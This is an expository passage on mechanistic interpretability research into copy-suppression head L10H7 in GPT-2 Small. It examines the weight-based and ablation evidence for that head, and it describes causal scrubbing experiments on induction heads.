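The examples from real text show that L10H7 often suppresses the token it attends to. The weights can show whether it would do so for any token in the vocabulary. Let u(t) be the unembedding vector of token t, and let e(s) be a vector that represents source token s. If the head attended only to s, it would change the logit of t by

OV effect(t, s) = u(t)ᵀ · OV · e(s)

ignoring the final normalisation. With about 50,000 tokens, this gives a square table of some 2.5 billion numbers. The column for "love" contains the change in every token's logit when the head attends to "love". If the head performs copy suppression, the entry for "love" itself should be among the most negative in that column.

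For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own entry was among the ten most negative in its column. This would happen for about 0.02% of tokens if the entries were in random order. For 98.86% of tokens, the entry was in the lowest 5% of its column.

For e(s), McDougall and colleagues use the token's "effective embedding". They compute it by passing the token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents the token, through the first MLP layer, MLP0, without letting any other token influence the result. They use this instead of the embedding itself because earlier studies of GPT-2 Small found that later components often identify a token mainly from MLP0's output. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers don't seem to need it.

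A calculation from the weights assumes that the source position contains information about only one token, but in real text it also contains information about the context. To check the result, McDougall and colleagues collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on the source. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. This is close to the 84.70% calculated from the weights, so the simplification has little effect on this part of the explanation.

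Many of the exceptions are function words. The tokens the head suppresses least when it attends to them include "of", "that", "their" and "the". Suppressing copies of these words would do little to improve the model's predictions, because one occurrence of "the" hardly changes the chance of another.

The head also suppresses tokens closely related to the source token. In 42% of the pairs, the source ranked second to tenth among the most suppressed tokens. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the source, such as "prison" for "prisons", or the same word with different capitalisation or a space in front. Such variants have similar vectors, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.520 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), which McDougall and colleagues consider too low to fully explain the effect. They suggest calling the behaviour semantic copy suppression.

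A different method also links L10H7 with suppression. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses an auxiliary network to break an attention layer's output into many features, few of which are active at once. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, some of these features strongly lower the logit of a token from the context, and L10H7 contributes more to them than any other head. This result supports the third step, suppression, but doesn't test what makes the head attend to the token.

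### Where the head attends

For the second step, the head has to attend to a token because the model is predicting it. McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention score that the head would give source token b if the residual stream contained only a prediction of token a:

QK score(a, b) = u(a)ᵀ · QK · e(b)

For 95.72% of tokens, the token itself got the highest score. So if the residual stream predicts "love", the head scores "love" above every other source token in the vocabulary. This is a harder test than real text, where "love" only has to outscore the other tokens in the context.

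A head could also pass the test just by matching similar vectors, without responding to predictions at all. This simpler explanation has to be ruled out because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector that predicts "love" is closely related to the vector that represents "love" as input. The head might, for instance, attend to earlier copies of the current token, which in "All's fair in love and" would mean another "and".

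McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the effective embedding of token a as the query, so that the query represented reading a instead of predicting it. They also ran both versions on L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the current token. The table gives the median rank of the matching token among all possible source tokens, where 1 is best.

| Head | Query predicts the token | Query represents the current token |
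|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | about 80 |
| L3H0 | about 1,900 | 2 |

L10H7 matches tokens much better when the query represents a prediction than when it represents the current token, and the other head does the reverse. With the current token as the query, L10H7 still ranks the matching token 80th out of 50,000, which is far above chance. The control rules out the idea that L10H7 only compares similar vectors.

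The QK result transfers less well to real text than the OV result does. McDougall and colleagues took the completions where L10H7 helped most and found the two tokens it attended to most in each, excluding the start-of-text marker. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21. When they kept only the part of the key input along the token's effective embedding, attention fell by a median of 0.09. A better stand-in for the key, taken from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the start marker, cut this loss to 0.06.

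Attention also fell in many cases when McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the query along the predicted token's unembedding vector. Something else in the query therefore affects where the head attends, and they don't know what it represents. They doubt that it serves a separate purpose, because it tends to matter on the same prompts as the unembedding part. In IOI, both parts come from the name movers. The weights show that a prediction is enough to direct the head's attention, but on real text the unembedding vector only partly captures the form in which the prediction reaches the head.

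### One rule behind several labels

Researchers had already given heads like L10H7 different names depending on the task. In work on IOI, they called L10H7 and L11H10 negative name movers. Researchers at Anthropic had separately found anti-induction heads. Given "lamp river stone lamp", an induction head attends to "river" and raises its logit, while an anti-induction head attends to the same token and lowers its logit.

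Copy suppression explains the behaviour in both the repeated sequence and IOI. In the repeated sequence, induction heads write a prediction of "river" into the residual stream, and a later head suppresses it, just as it suppresses the name movers' prediction of "John" in IOI. This head doesn't need to detect names or repeated sequences.

If this is right, heads that do one should tend to do the other. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several families of models by how much each directly suppressed the right answer in the two tasks. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on each. This is a weaker test than comparing all heads, because it leaves out those that suppress on only one task. When they replaced IOI with ordinary text, they found no heads that suppressed in one setting and promoted in the other, but some suppressed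 in only one. So copy suppression probably unifies the two labels for L10H7, but not for every head given one of them.

An earlier study of false statements gave L10H7 and L11H10 a third label, "factual recall heads". Given "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 Small usually repeats "Indonesian", and the two heads work against this. The label suggests that they suppress answers that conflict with what the model learned in training. If they perform copy suppression, they should suppress a true answer just as strongly.

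Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the two explanations by multiplying the two heads' attention to the stated answer. When the word "Redefine" preceded each false statement, a tenfold increase raised the number of correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. Boosting random heads in the same layers mostly left the model repeating the false answer. They then replaced every false statement with the true one, so that the model only had to copy. In this test, boosting the two heads lowered accuracy to below 90% with a fivefold increase and below 70% with a tenfold one.

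The heads also don't seem to supply the facts. In 62% of the prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention by ten, the model answered correctly on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. Suppressing "Indonesian" therefore helps mainly when the right answer is elsewhere in the text. Multiplying attention by ten is crude, and they boosted both heads together, so the experiment can't measure what L10H7 does alone. But the boost also harmed true answers, which is hard to explain if the heads suppress only falsehoods.

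### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most lowered the model's preference for the right answer in IOI, so the test can find negative heads without any IOI prompts. They also found copy suppression in Pythia models, though it was weaker. These models were trained without dropout and have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so copy suppression requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix.

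In the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, the strongest copy suppression heads had much smaller direct effects than those in the smaller models. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour over more of them. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the Llama-2 heads didn't divide into those that promote the right name and those that oppose it, so these models may do the task differently.

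Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the OV and QK tests to find copy suppression heads in other models and added up their direct effects on IOI. In the intact models, the heads reduced the right name's lead by these amounts:

| Model | Reduction in logits | As a share of the model's final logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.1 | 25% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.2 | 5% |
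| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 9% |

This total covers all the heads that passed the tests, so the decline in Pythia isn't just the same suppression spread over more heads, unless many weak ones fail the tests. The decline also affects what an ablation measures. Gupta and colleagues removed enough name-copying heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In Pythia-410M, the right name's lead was then about 0.05 logits above normal, because the suppression heads and other components made up for the whole loss. In Pythia-12B, the lead fell by 0.38. Someone looking only at the output would conclude that name copying matters in the large model and not in the small one.

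*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that copy suppression heads in Pythia improve performance on IOI by suppressing the wrong name. By their account, the residual stream already predicts both names before these heads, which then suppress the name that occurs more often in the sentence. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who found that such heads reduce the right name's lead. However, the two groups selected heads differently, and one model may contain heads of both kinds. The copy suppression rule does not specify which of two predicted names a head will attend to, so copy suppression can help or hurt performance on a task.

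The behaviour may also be less uniform in larger models. Campregher and colleagues compared prompts about places, languages and organisations. In GPT-2 Small, the strength of L10H7 and L11H10 varied with the type of answer, but both heads always worked against the copied falsehood. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads mattered for one type of answer and hardly at all for another. One head supported the true answer on languages and the copied falsehood on places. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B belong to different model families, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

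### Why would training produce such heads?

McDougall and colleagues discuss three theories of why negative heads form, and consider all of them speculative.

According to the calibration theory, negative heads form to prevent overconfidence. Raising a prediction from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 if the prediction is right, but raises it by about 2.3 if it is wrong, because every other token's probability falls to a tenth of what it was. A head that holds back such predictions could therefore lower the average loss. L10H7 does make the model's predictions less concentrated, and by McDougall and colleagues' measure it reduces overconfidence, while most heads increase it. However, they also write that removing its direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so one of the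 two statements is probably a slip. Better calibration could also be a by-product of suppressing wrong copies.

The second theory is that negative heads form to correct naive copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early in training a model may learn to repeat them too readily. If the theory is right, copying should appear before suppression. McDougall and colleagues proposed checking this in saved training checkpoints, and *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since done so for Pythia.

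Early in training, these models go through a phase in which they prefer the wrong name in IOI. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on general text was still falling. Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads that were copying the repeated name. Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804. They also identified the head that helps most in the finished model by lowering the repeated name, and followed it back through training:

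| Pythia-160M | Head's attention to the name's second mention | Head's direct effect on the name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

At training step 2,000, copying was already doing harm, but this head was barely active. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's weights in that early model with its fully trained weights and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, 35% of the way to its final value. The same replacement closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B.

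The naive copying theory predicts this order, but the order doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might produce the same order, and that settling the question would require changing how copying develops and measuring the effect on suppression. They also chose the head for its effect on the task, so it may not pass the OV and QK tests for copy suppression.

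Gupta and colleagues found related evidence in Pythia models. In the four smaller models they studied, the correct name's lead under the logit lens rises above its final value in the middle layers, then falls. In the two largest, the lead peaks at the output, and there is less suppression. During training, the amount of suppression roughly follows the size of the middle-layer overshoot. This association is consistent with suppression developing to correct excessive copying, but doesn't establish it.

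The third theory is that negative heads form to cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In a model that does this, a token's embedding passes straight through the residual stream and acts as a prediction that the same token will come next. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and similar models from Stanford, all of which share the matrix. But Pythia models have negative heads without sharing it, so this can't be the only cause. Checking whether these heads attend mostly to the current token early in training could test the theory.

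The exceptions for function words don't help to choose between the theories. Function words have small unembedding vectors, which may make overconfident predictions of them less likely and would also weaken the effect of a shared matrix. There is also little reason to copy them naively. McDougall and colleagues caution that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. For example, the head might have started to suppress related words only after it had started to suppress exact copies.

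## Head L10H7: what "76.9% explained" measures

To find out how much of L10H7's effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They call this deletion copy suppression-preserving ablation. The head's output at a destination token D is a sum of result vectors r(S), one for each source token S, weighted by attention A(D, S). The ablation restricts both the result vectors and the choice of source tokens.

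### What the ablation keeps

The OV part restricts what the head can write. Let û(S) be the unembedding vector of source token S, scaled to length 1. The ablation replaces each result vector with

kept part of r(S) = min(0, r(S) · û(S)) · û(S)

When the head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, the dot product is negative, and the ablation keeps only the part of the result vector that points opposite to that token's direction, û(S). When the dot product is positive, the ablation keeps nothing. In two dimensions, with û(S) = (1, 0), a result vector of (−3, 2) becomes (−3, 0), and one of (1, 2) becomes (0, 0). The real vectors have 768 dimensions, and the ablation keeps at most one direction of each.

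The QK part limits which source tokens keep their result vectors. At each destination, McDougall and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream and rank the source tokens by the next-token probability it gives them. They keep the result vectors of the top 5% and replace the others with averages.

In "All's fair in love and", the residual stream at "and" already predicts "love". The ablation therefore keeps the part of the result vector from "love" that points against "love", and replaces the result vectors from "fair" and "in" with averages. The filter keeps more source tokens in longer texts. At the thousandth token it keeps 50, most of which probably have little chance of coming next.

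The researchers arrived at this design by repeatedly running a version on OpenWebText, looking for apparent copy suppression that it missed, and adjusting it. Such tuning can inflate a score, but a rule with so few adjustable parts can overfit only slightly.

The score is the fraction explained, with mean ablation of the head's direct effect as the baseline:

fraction explained = 1 − D(preserving ablation) / D(mean ablation)

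Each D is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, averaged over OpenWebText.

| What the ablation restricts | Fraction explained |
|---|---|
| Only what the head writes (OV) | 81.1% |
| Only which source tokens count (QK) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of completions where the head matters most | 88.1% |

The OV restriction alone leaves 18.9% of the effect unexplained, compared with 4.8% for the QK restriction. These add up to 23.7%, close to the 23.1% left unexplained when both apply, so the two restrictions seem to remove largely different parts of the effect.

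For the last row, McDougall and colleagues sorted completions into 100 groups by how much mean ablation changed the predictions. Copy suppression explains the head best where the head has the largest effect. Since the top group scores above 76.9%, the other 99 groups together must score below 76.9%. The overall 76.9% is calculated by averaging the KL divergences before dividing, so completions where the head hardly matters have little influence on it.

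### Only the direct path counts

The baseline removes only what L10H7 writes directly to the output, so the score leaves out what the head does through later components, including its interaction with L11H10. McDougall and colleagues concentrate on the direct path because it accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. But the score uses KL divergence, and the direct path may account for a different share of the head's effect on that measure.

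An advantage of testing only the direct path is that the denominator of the 76.9% is probably less inflated than it would be if the whole head were ablated. Li and Janson found that mean ablation often exaggerates a component's importance because the replacement value gives later layers misleading information, but on the direct path no later layer receives that value. The mean should also be close to the least damaging constant here, because the path to the logits is linear apart from the final normalisation, and KL divergence behaves much like a squared error when changes are small.

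### Why loss gives 82% or 45%

McDougall and colleagues also calculated the score from the change in loss, in two ways. One averages the changes with their signs, so that gains and losses cancel. The other averages their absolute sizes. An invented example with two completions shows the difference:

| | Head's direct effect removed | Only copy suppression kept |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss on the first completion | +0.30 | +0.10 |
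| Change in loss on the second completion | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Net change | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Total absolute change | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The head helps on the first completion and hurts on the second. Copy suppression explains 80% of the net effect (1 − 0.02/0.10) but 64% of the absolute effect (1 − 0.18/0.50). If the second change under the preserving ablation were −0.10 instead of −0.08, the net score would rise to 100% even though the ablation would be less accurate.

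On OpenWebText, the net score is 82% and the absolute score is 45%. Cancellation matters a great deal for L10H7 because the head harms almost as many completions as it helps. Mixed effects are also common outside negative heads. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, even though they are useful on average.

McDougall and colleagues attribute the low absolute score mainly to the many completions where the head is of little use. The absolute score is 73.3% in the group with the most extreme changes in loss. They also point out that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If an ablation halves a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.05%, the KL divergence is about 0.0002, but the loss rises by 0.69 whenever that token comes next. The preserving ablation misses many such effects because it keeps only source tokens that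 the model already predicts fairly strongly.

Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% is probably arithmetic. Halving an error in the logits cuts KL divergence to about a quarter, but cuts the change in loss only to about half. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, removing the head raises one token's logit by 0.4, and the preserving ablation raises it by 0.2. The KL divergences are 0.0199 and 0.0050, so the fraction explained is 75%. If the other token comes next, the loss rises by 0.220 and 0.105, so the fraction explained is only 52%.

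The 76.9% and the 45% may therefore describe errors of similar size. The square root of the leftover 23.1% is 0.48, which suggests that the logit error from the preserving ablation is typically about half the error from removing the head. This estimate is rough because it treats all completions alike, but it shows why the 76.9% figure makes the explanation seem more precise than it is.

Net loss is a reasonable measure of how much of the head's average benefit comes from copy suppression. Absolute loss is a better test of whether the explanation is complete, because it counts every completion where the explanation gets the head's effect wrong, including those where the head makes the prediction worse.

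### Attention without an explanation

The preserving ablation keeps the head's real attention weights, so if L10H7 puts 60% of its attention on "love" in one sentence and 5% in another, both numbers stay the same as in the intact model. The ablation also keeps how strongly each result vector points against its token. The high QK score shows that nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from attending to tokens that are fairly likely to come next, but not that the prediction determines how much attention those tokens get.

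McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we do not explain precisely when or how much copy suppression is activated". They also ran a harder test, in which the head's attention depended only on the predictions. For each source token, they recalculated the attention score using only the part of the destination's residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the effect.

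The 25% explained in the harder test should be compared with 95.2%, because that test did not restrict what the head writes. Replacing the real attention weights with weights calculated from the predictions raises the unexplained share from 4.8% to 75%.

The worst failures often involved proper nouns. The intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the ablated version did. In response, McDougall and colleagues let the query use the unembedding vectors of related words as well, so that a prediction of "prison" could draw attention to "prisons". They also fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one to multiply its attention score and one to add to it. With both changes, the test recovered 61%.

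The researchers fitted these numbers and scored the result on separate data, so the improvement isn't just memorisation. But there are about 100,000 corrections, two for each of some 50,000 tokens. They reflect the head's tendency to attend more readily to some tokens than to others, but not the reason for it. McDougall and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed, so it is unclear how much related words alone would have raised the score.

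Even after the changes, the KL divergence from the intact model was at least 0.1 on 57 of 6,000 completions. On 39 of these, the intact head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers write that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions", but then that the failures look like copy suppression that the test missed. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The frequency of capitalised words supports the second, at least for the 57 worst cases, but it is little evidence about the smaller errors that make up much of the rest.

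The paper reports no score for recalculated attention combined with the OV restriction. If the losses from each added up, as they nearly do in the main test, the combination would explain about 42% of the effect, even with the fitted corrections. The true figure could differ, because wrong attention weights also change how much the OV restriction matters.

### How other heads score

A test of copy suppression should give low scores to heads that do something else. McDougall and colleagues checked this by running the ablation on all 36 heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but the QK and OV restrictions also recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads.

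This is less surprising for the QK part, which doesn't test for suppression. A name mover that attends to "John" because "John" is a likely continuation would pass the filter, as would a head that suppresses "John". The OV part is more specific because it discards anything that raises the attended token's logit. McDougall and colleagues also ran a version that kept both signs, and a copying head could pass that version too.

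The comparison supports the claim that L10H7 is the clearest case among the heads tested. But it also makes a score above 50% weak evidence for copy suppression in any other head, and part of the 76.9% may reflect properties common to many late heads. Recalculating attention from predictions would probably separate the heads better. In the 2024 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues expect such tests to recover less for other heads, but they give no results. The 25% and 61% therefore have no baseline either.

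As a control on the output side, an experimenter could also project each result vector onto the unembedding vector of an unrelated token instead of the attended one. If this recovered little for L10H7, the high OV score would have to come from suppressing the attended token in particular.

### Related words and function words

Much of what the OV restriction discards is probably suppression of related words. In about 38% of the strongly attended pairs in OpenWebText, the head suppressed a related word more than it suppressed the source token.

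McDougall and colleagues define related words by fixed rules. The rules cover words that differ only in capitalisation, spacing or number, words with a shared root, such as "drive" and "driving", and fragments from different ways of splitting the same word. For example, GPT-2 splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when there is no space in front. When the head attends to "keley", it can suppress the whole-word token "Berkeley", which is a separate vocabulary entry.

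A small calculation shows why the preserving ablation handles these cases badly. Suppose "prisons" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "prison" has (0.52, 0.85), so that their similarity matches the average McDougall and colleagues found. Suppose also that the head attends to "prisons" and writes (−2, −1.5).

| | Change in the logit of "prisons" | Change in the logit of "prison" |
|---|---|---|
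| Full result vector | −2.00 | −2.32 |
| After the OV restriction | −2.00 | −1.04 |

The full vector suppresses the singular most. The restricted vector suppresses the plural as much as the full vector does, but the singular less than half as much. So if the model was about to predict "prison", the ablation has removed most of the head's effect.

McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour semantic copy suppression, which is a little broad for the evidence because their rules cover forms of the same word but not synonyms or other links in meaning. They widened the query test to include related words but report no score for an OV restriction widened in the same way. That score would almost certainly be higher, partly because a wider projection removes less of the head's output, so it would need to be compared with the score for an equally wide projection onto unrelated words.

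Function words are a different kind of exception, because the head hardly suppresses them. In one count, McDougall and colleagues found 3,724 tokens, about 7% of the vocabulary, that the head doesn't copy-suppress. A random sample of them included "plainly", "utterly" and "Before", but few nouns. The 7% figure understates how often these exceptions occur in text, because it counts "the" only once, the same as a rare surname. The preserving ablation keeps only suppression of the attended token, so it discards nearly everything the head writes when it attends to a function word. McDougall and colleagues don't say whether that output has any purpose.

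### The missing part of the query

What the head reads from the residual stream is a larger gap in the explanation. In the IOI task, McDougall and colleagues split the attention score to find out which signals make L10H7 prefer "John" to "Mary". Let q be the residual stream that supplies the query, and let k(John) and k(Mary) be the vectors at the two names. The difference in score is

Δs = qᵀ · QK · ( k(John) − k(Mary) )

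This expression is linear in q, so Δs can be divided among the components that contribute to q. The largest shares came from two name movers, L9H9 and L9H6. McDougall and colleagues then split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding vector of "John" and a part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more than the part along the vector. It would have contributed nothing if the head responded only to the prediction of "John".

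The prediction still has a causal effect. As the researchers added more of L9H9's output along the unembedding vector to L10H7's query, the head paid more attention to "John". The name movers also account for most of the head's preference. When they replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 with values from sentences about other people, the head gave "John" only 0.08 more attention than "Mary". So the researchers know which heads supply the signal and that part of it is a prediction, but they can't identify the other part.

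Name movers may mark a copied word in a second way, besides raising its logit, and L10H7 may have learned to respond to both marks. This would fit the finding that the two parts of the query tend to matter on the same prompts. The head would still perform copy suppression, but it would detect copying differently than the simple account describes. Identifying what the second part represents could raise the 25% considerably without changing the main idea.

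### How comprehensive was the account?

McDougall and colleagues subtitled their 2023 paper *Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head*, then changed the subtitle to *Comprehensively Understanding a Motif in Language Model Attention Heads* for the version published in 2024. The abstract now describes copy suppression as an algorithm found in various heads and models, with L10H7 as the main example. The new subtitle is easier to defend, because understanding an algorithm doesn't require accounting for everything that one head does.

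The figure stayed the same, but the 2024 abstract adds that the motif explains 76.9% of the head's impact "alone". That word is too strong for a test that takes the attention weights from the intact model. Both versions also claim that "at least" 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression, but the figure is better read as the result of one particular test than as a lower limit. It could be too low, because the ablation deletes suppression of related words, which arguably belongs to the same algorithm, or too high, because the ablation keeps attention that the algorithm hasn't been shown to produce.

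McDougall and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. They don't fully understand the query, either for copy suppression or for self-repair, and they don't know how far their results transfer. They found copy suppression in larger models but don't understand its mechanism there.

The researchers nevertheless call their work, to the best of their knowledge, the most comprehensive description to date of a component's complete role in a language model. They argue that earlier studies either explained components only on narrow sets of prompts, as in IOI, or reached a similar level of detail only in toy models, as with induction heads. For L10H7, they proposed a trigger and an effect, and tested both on a broad sample of text like the model's training data. The claim is plausible as a comparison with work up to 2023, but the tests leave too much of the head's behaviour unexplained to justify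 the phrase "complete role".

An unsigned, undated online review, *Case Study*, rates the evidence as "causally suggestive", one grade below "mechanistically supported". It accepts the account of how the head lowers a token's logit, but finds that the researchers described what activates the head without establishing the cause. The recalculated attention scores support the same conclusion. The review also notes that the evidence relies on a single ablation method and has no confidence intervals, so there is no estimate of how much the 76.9% might vary with the sample of text.

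Some of the review's other objections don't hold. It lists tests in other architectures as missing, although McDougall and colleagues report results for Pythia and Llama-2. It also lists amplification as untried, but Campregher and colleagues amplified L10H7 and L11H10 together. Their result supports a general form of copy suppression, though it can't measure how much of L10H7's ordinary effect the mechanism explains. Neither the review nor Campregher and colleagues recalculated the 76.9%.

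The review also raises the possibility that copy suppression is a by-product of a broader function, such as correcting predictions in general. The weights limit how broad that function could be, because L10H7 suppresses predictions of the tokens it attends to, and it can attend only to tokens already in the text. It therefore has no obvious way to correct a mistaken prediction of a word that hasn't appeared in any form.

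L10H7 may also have been an unusually favourable choice. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles, which would leave at most about 14 of the 144 heads with only one. For the others, even a perfect description of one role would omit the rest, and the fraction explained would depend heavily on how often each role comes up in the test data.

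## Induction heads: testing every step of a hypothesis

The account of L10H7 was weakest in explaining why the head attends where it does. McDougall and colleagues tested this part by recalculating the head's attention from the model's predictions. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier run a similar test on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They tested separately what information determines where these heads attend and what information determines what they copy.

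### How two heads continue a repetition

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the next token should be "ley". More generally, if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head predicts B. In the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers:

1. At "ley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one token back and adds information about "urs" to the residual stream.
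2. At the second "urs", the induction head forms its query from "urs". The query matches the key at "ley", which now contains the information that "urs" came just before.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "ley" and raises its logit.

A head in the first layer can't do this alone. The vector at "ley" starts out representing only "ley" and its position, so nothing in it matches a query about "urs".

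The account claims that the induction head's queries come from the current token, its keys from the previous-token head, and its values (what the OV circuit reads at the source) from the source token. Any of these three claims could be wrong even if the head continues repetitions.

### Swapping whatever the hypothesis allows

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests all such claims together. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph of simple steps and states which part of the model carries out each step. This determines which activations (the values computed inside the network) should be interchangeable. The researcher then swaps activations at random wherever the hypothesis allows it and measures how well the model still performs.

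In their example, a model receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. Suppose the model is running on (5, 6, 7) and the experimenter wants to use activations from (8, 0, 4):

| Part | Supposed role | Result for (5, 6, 7) | Result for (8, 0, 4) | Is the swap allowed? |
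|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the first number above 3? | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Is the second number above 3? | yes | no | no |
| C | none | – | – | yes |
| D | Is either number above 3? | yes | yes | yes |

To make the first swap, the experimenter runs the model on (8, 0, 4), records A's activation and inserts it into the run on (5, 6, 7). The answer stays the same if A encodes only whether the first number is above 3, but it may change if A also encodes how large the number is and D uses this. B's activation can't come from (8, 0, 4), but it could come from (1, 9, 2).

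The full algorithm works backwards from the output and makes a new choice of input at every step, so a single run can mix activations from many inputs. In tests of Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about a model that checks whether parentheses balance, each run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

Redwood Research replaces activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because the hypothesis is usually that a part carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model would work without the part. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives the example of a network that normally uses module M2 but learned during dropout training to use M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation triggers this fallback and makes M2 look irrelevant, whereas resampling M2 damages performance. But as Li and Janson pointed out, resampling can feed the model false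 information, so some of the damage may not be evidence against the hypothesis.

### The simple account recovers 35%

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), a companion post, applies causal scrubbing to a small model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to choose one first-layer head as the previous-token head and two second-layer heads as induction heads. They tested the model on OpenWebText, but only at positions where the latest token was on a list of tokens after which repetition tends to improve on predictions from ordinary word-pair frequencies. The text didn't have to repeat itself at the tested position.

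Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. This is ordinary resample ablation, and it shows that the heads matter. But it would give the same result whatever the heads respond to. The researchers therefore used it as the zero point for scoring explanations:

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The input to the second layer at each position is the token's embedding plus the output of the first layer. Let e stand for the embedding and a for the first layer's output, with x as the real text and x′ as the unrelated one. If the queries depend only on the current token, the experimenter should be able to take the first layer's output from the wrong text:

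- ordinary input to the query: e(x) + a(x)
- scrubbed input to the query: e(x) + a(x′)

At the second "urs", the researchers kept the embedding of "urs" as input to the induction head's query but replaced everything the first layer adds with its output on an unrelated text. This recovered only 51% of the loss, so the queries rely heavily on the first layer. The same replacement for the values recovered 90%. For the keys, the researchers kept only what the previous-token head takes from the preceding token, which recovered 79%. All three restrictions together recovered 35%, equivalent to a loss of about 0.194.

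This test is stricter than removing a head because it keeps the head in place and changes its input. A head can be essential for continuing repetitions and still fail the test, as these heads did, if it uses information that the explanation leaves out.

### Five refinements

The researchers then looked for what they had left out.

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's vector in a predictable way. An induction head could learn to read the changed vector instead of the bare embedding. The first refinement therefore lets the induction heads receive this change, but takes the first layer's attention weights from the unrelated text. The induction heads can then use the first layer's usual effect, but not the way its attention responds to the current text.

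The second refinement lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, and a longer match may make the heads attend more strongly.

Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. At one occurrence of "Democratic", for example, a head also attended to all the earlier ones. Attention weights from another text can't reproduce this, because the copies are in different places. The third refinement leaves three such heads and the previous-token head intact. The fourth replaces this concession with the more specific claim that the three heads affect the queries just as they would if they attended only to the current token. Copies of a token all have the same embedding, so it makes little difference which copy a first-layer head reads.

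The fifth deals with exceptions in the previous-token head. In "I've", for instance, the head attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". The researchers wrote a short rule that marks positions as typical or atypical, based on quotation marks, full stops and the words "a", "an" and "to". They swapped this head's attention only between positions of the same type.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
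|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Usual effect of the first layer | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three heads treated as reading the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%. Errors in the queries, keys and values therefore seem to compound almost independently, so three claims that each look fairly good can together make a poor explanation.

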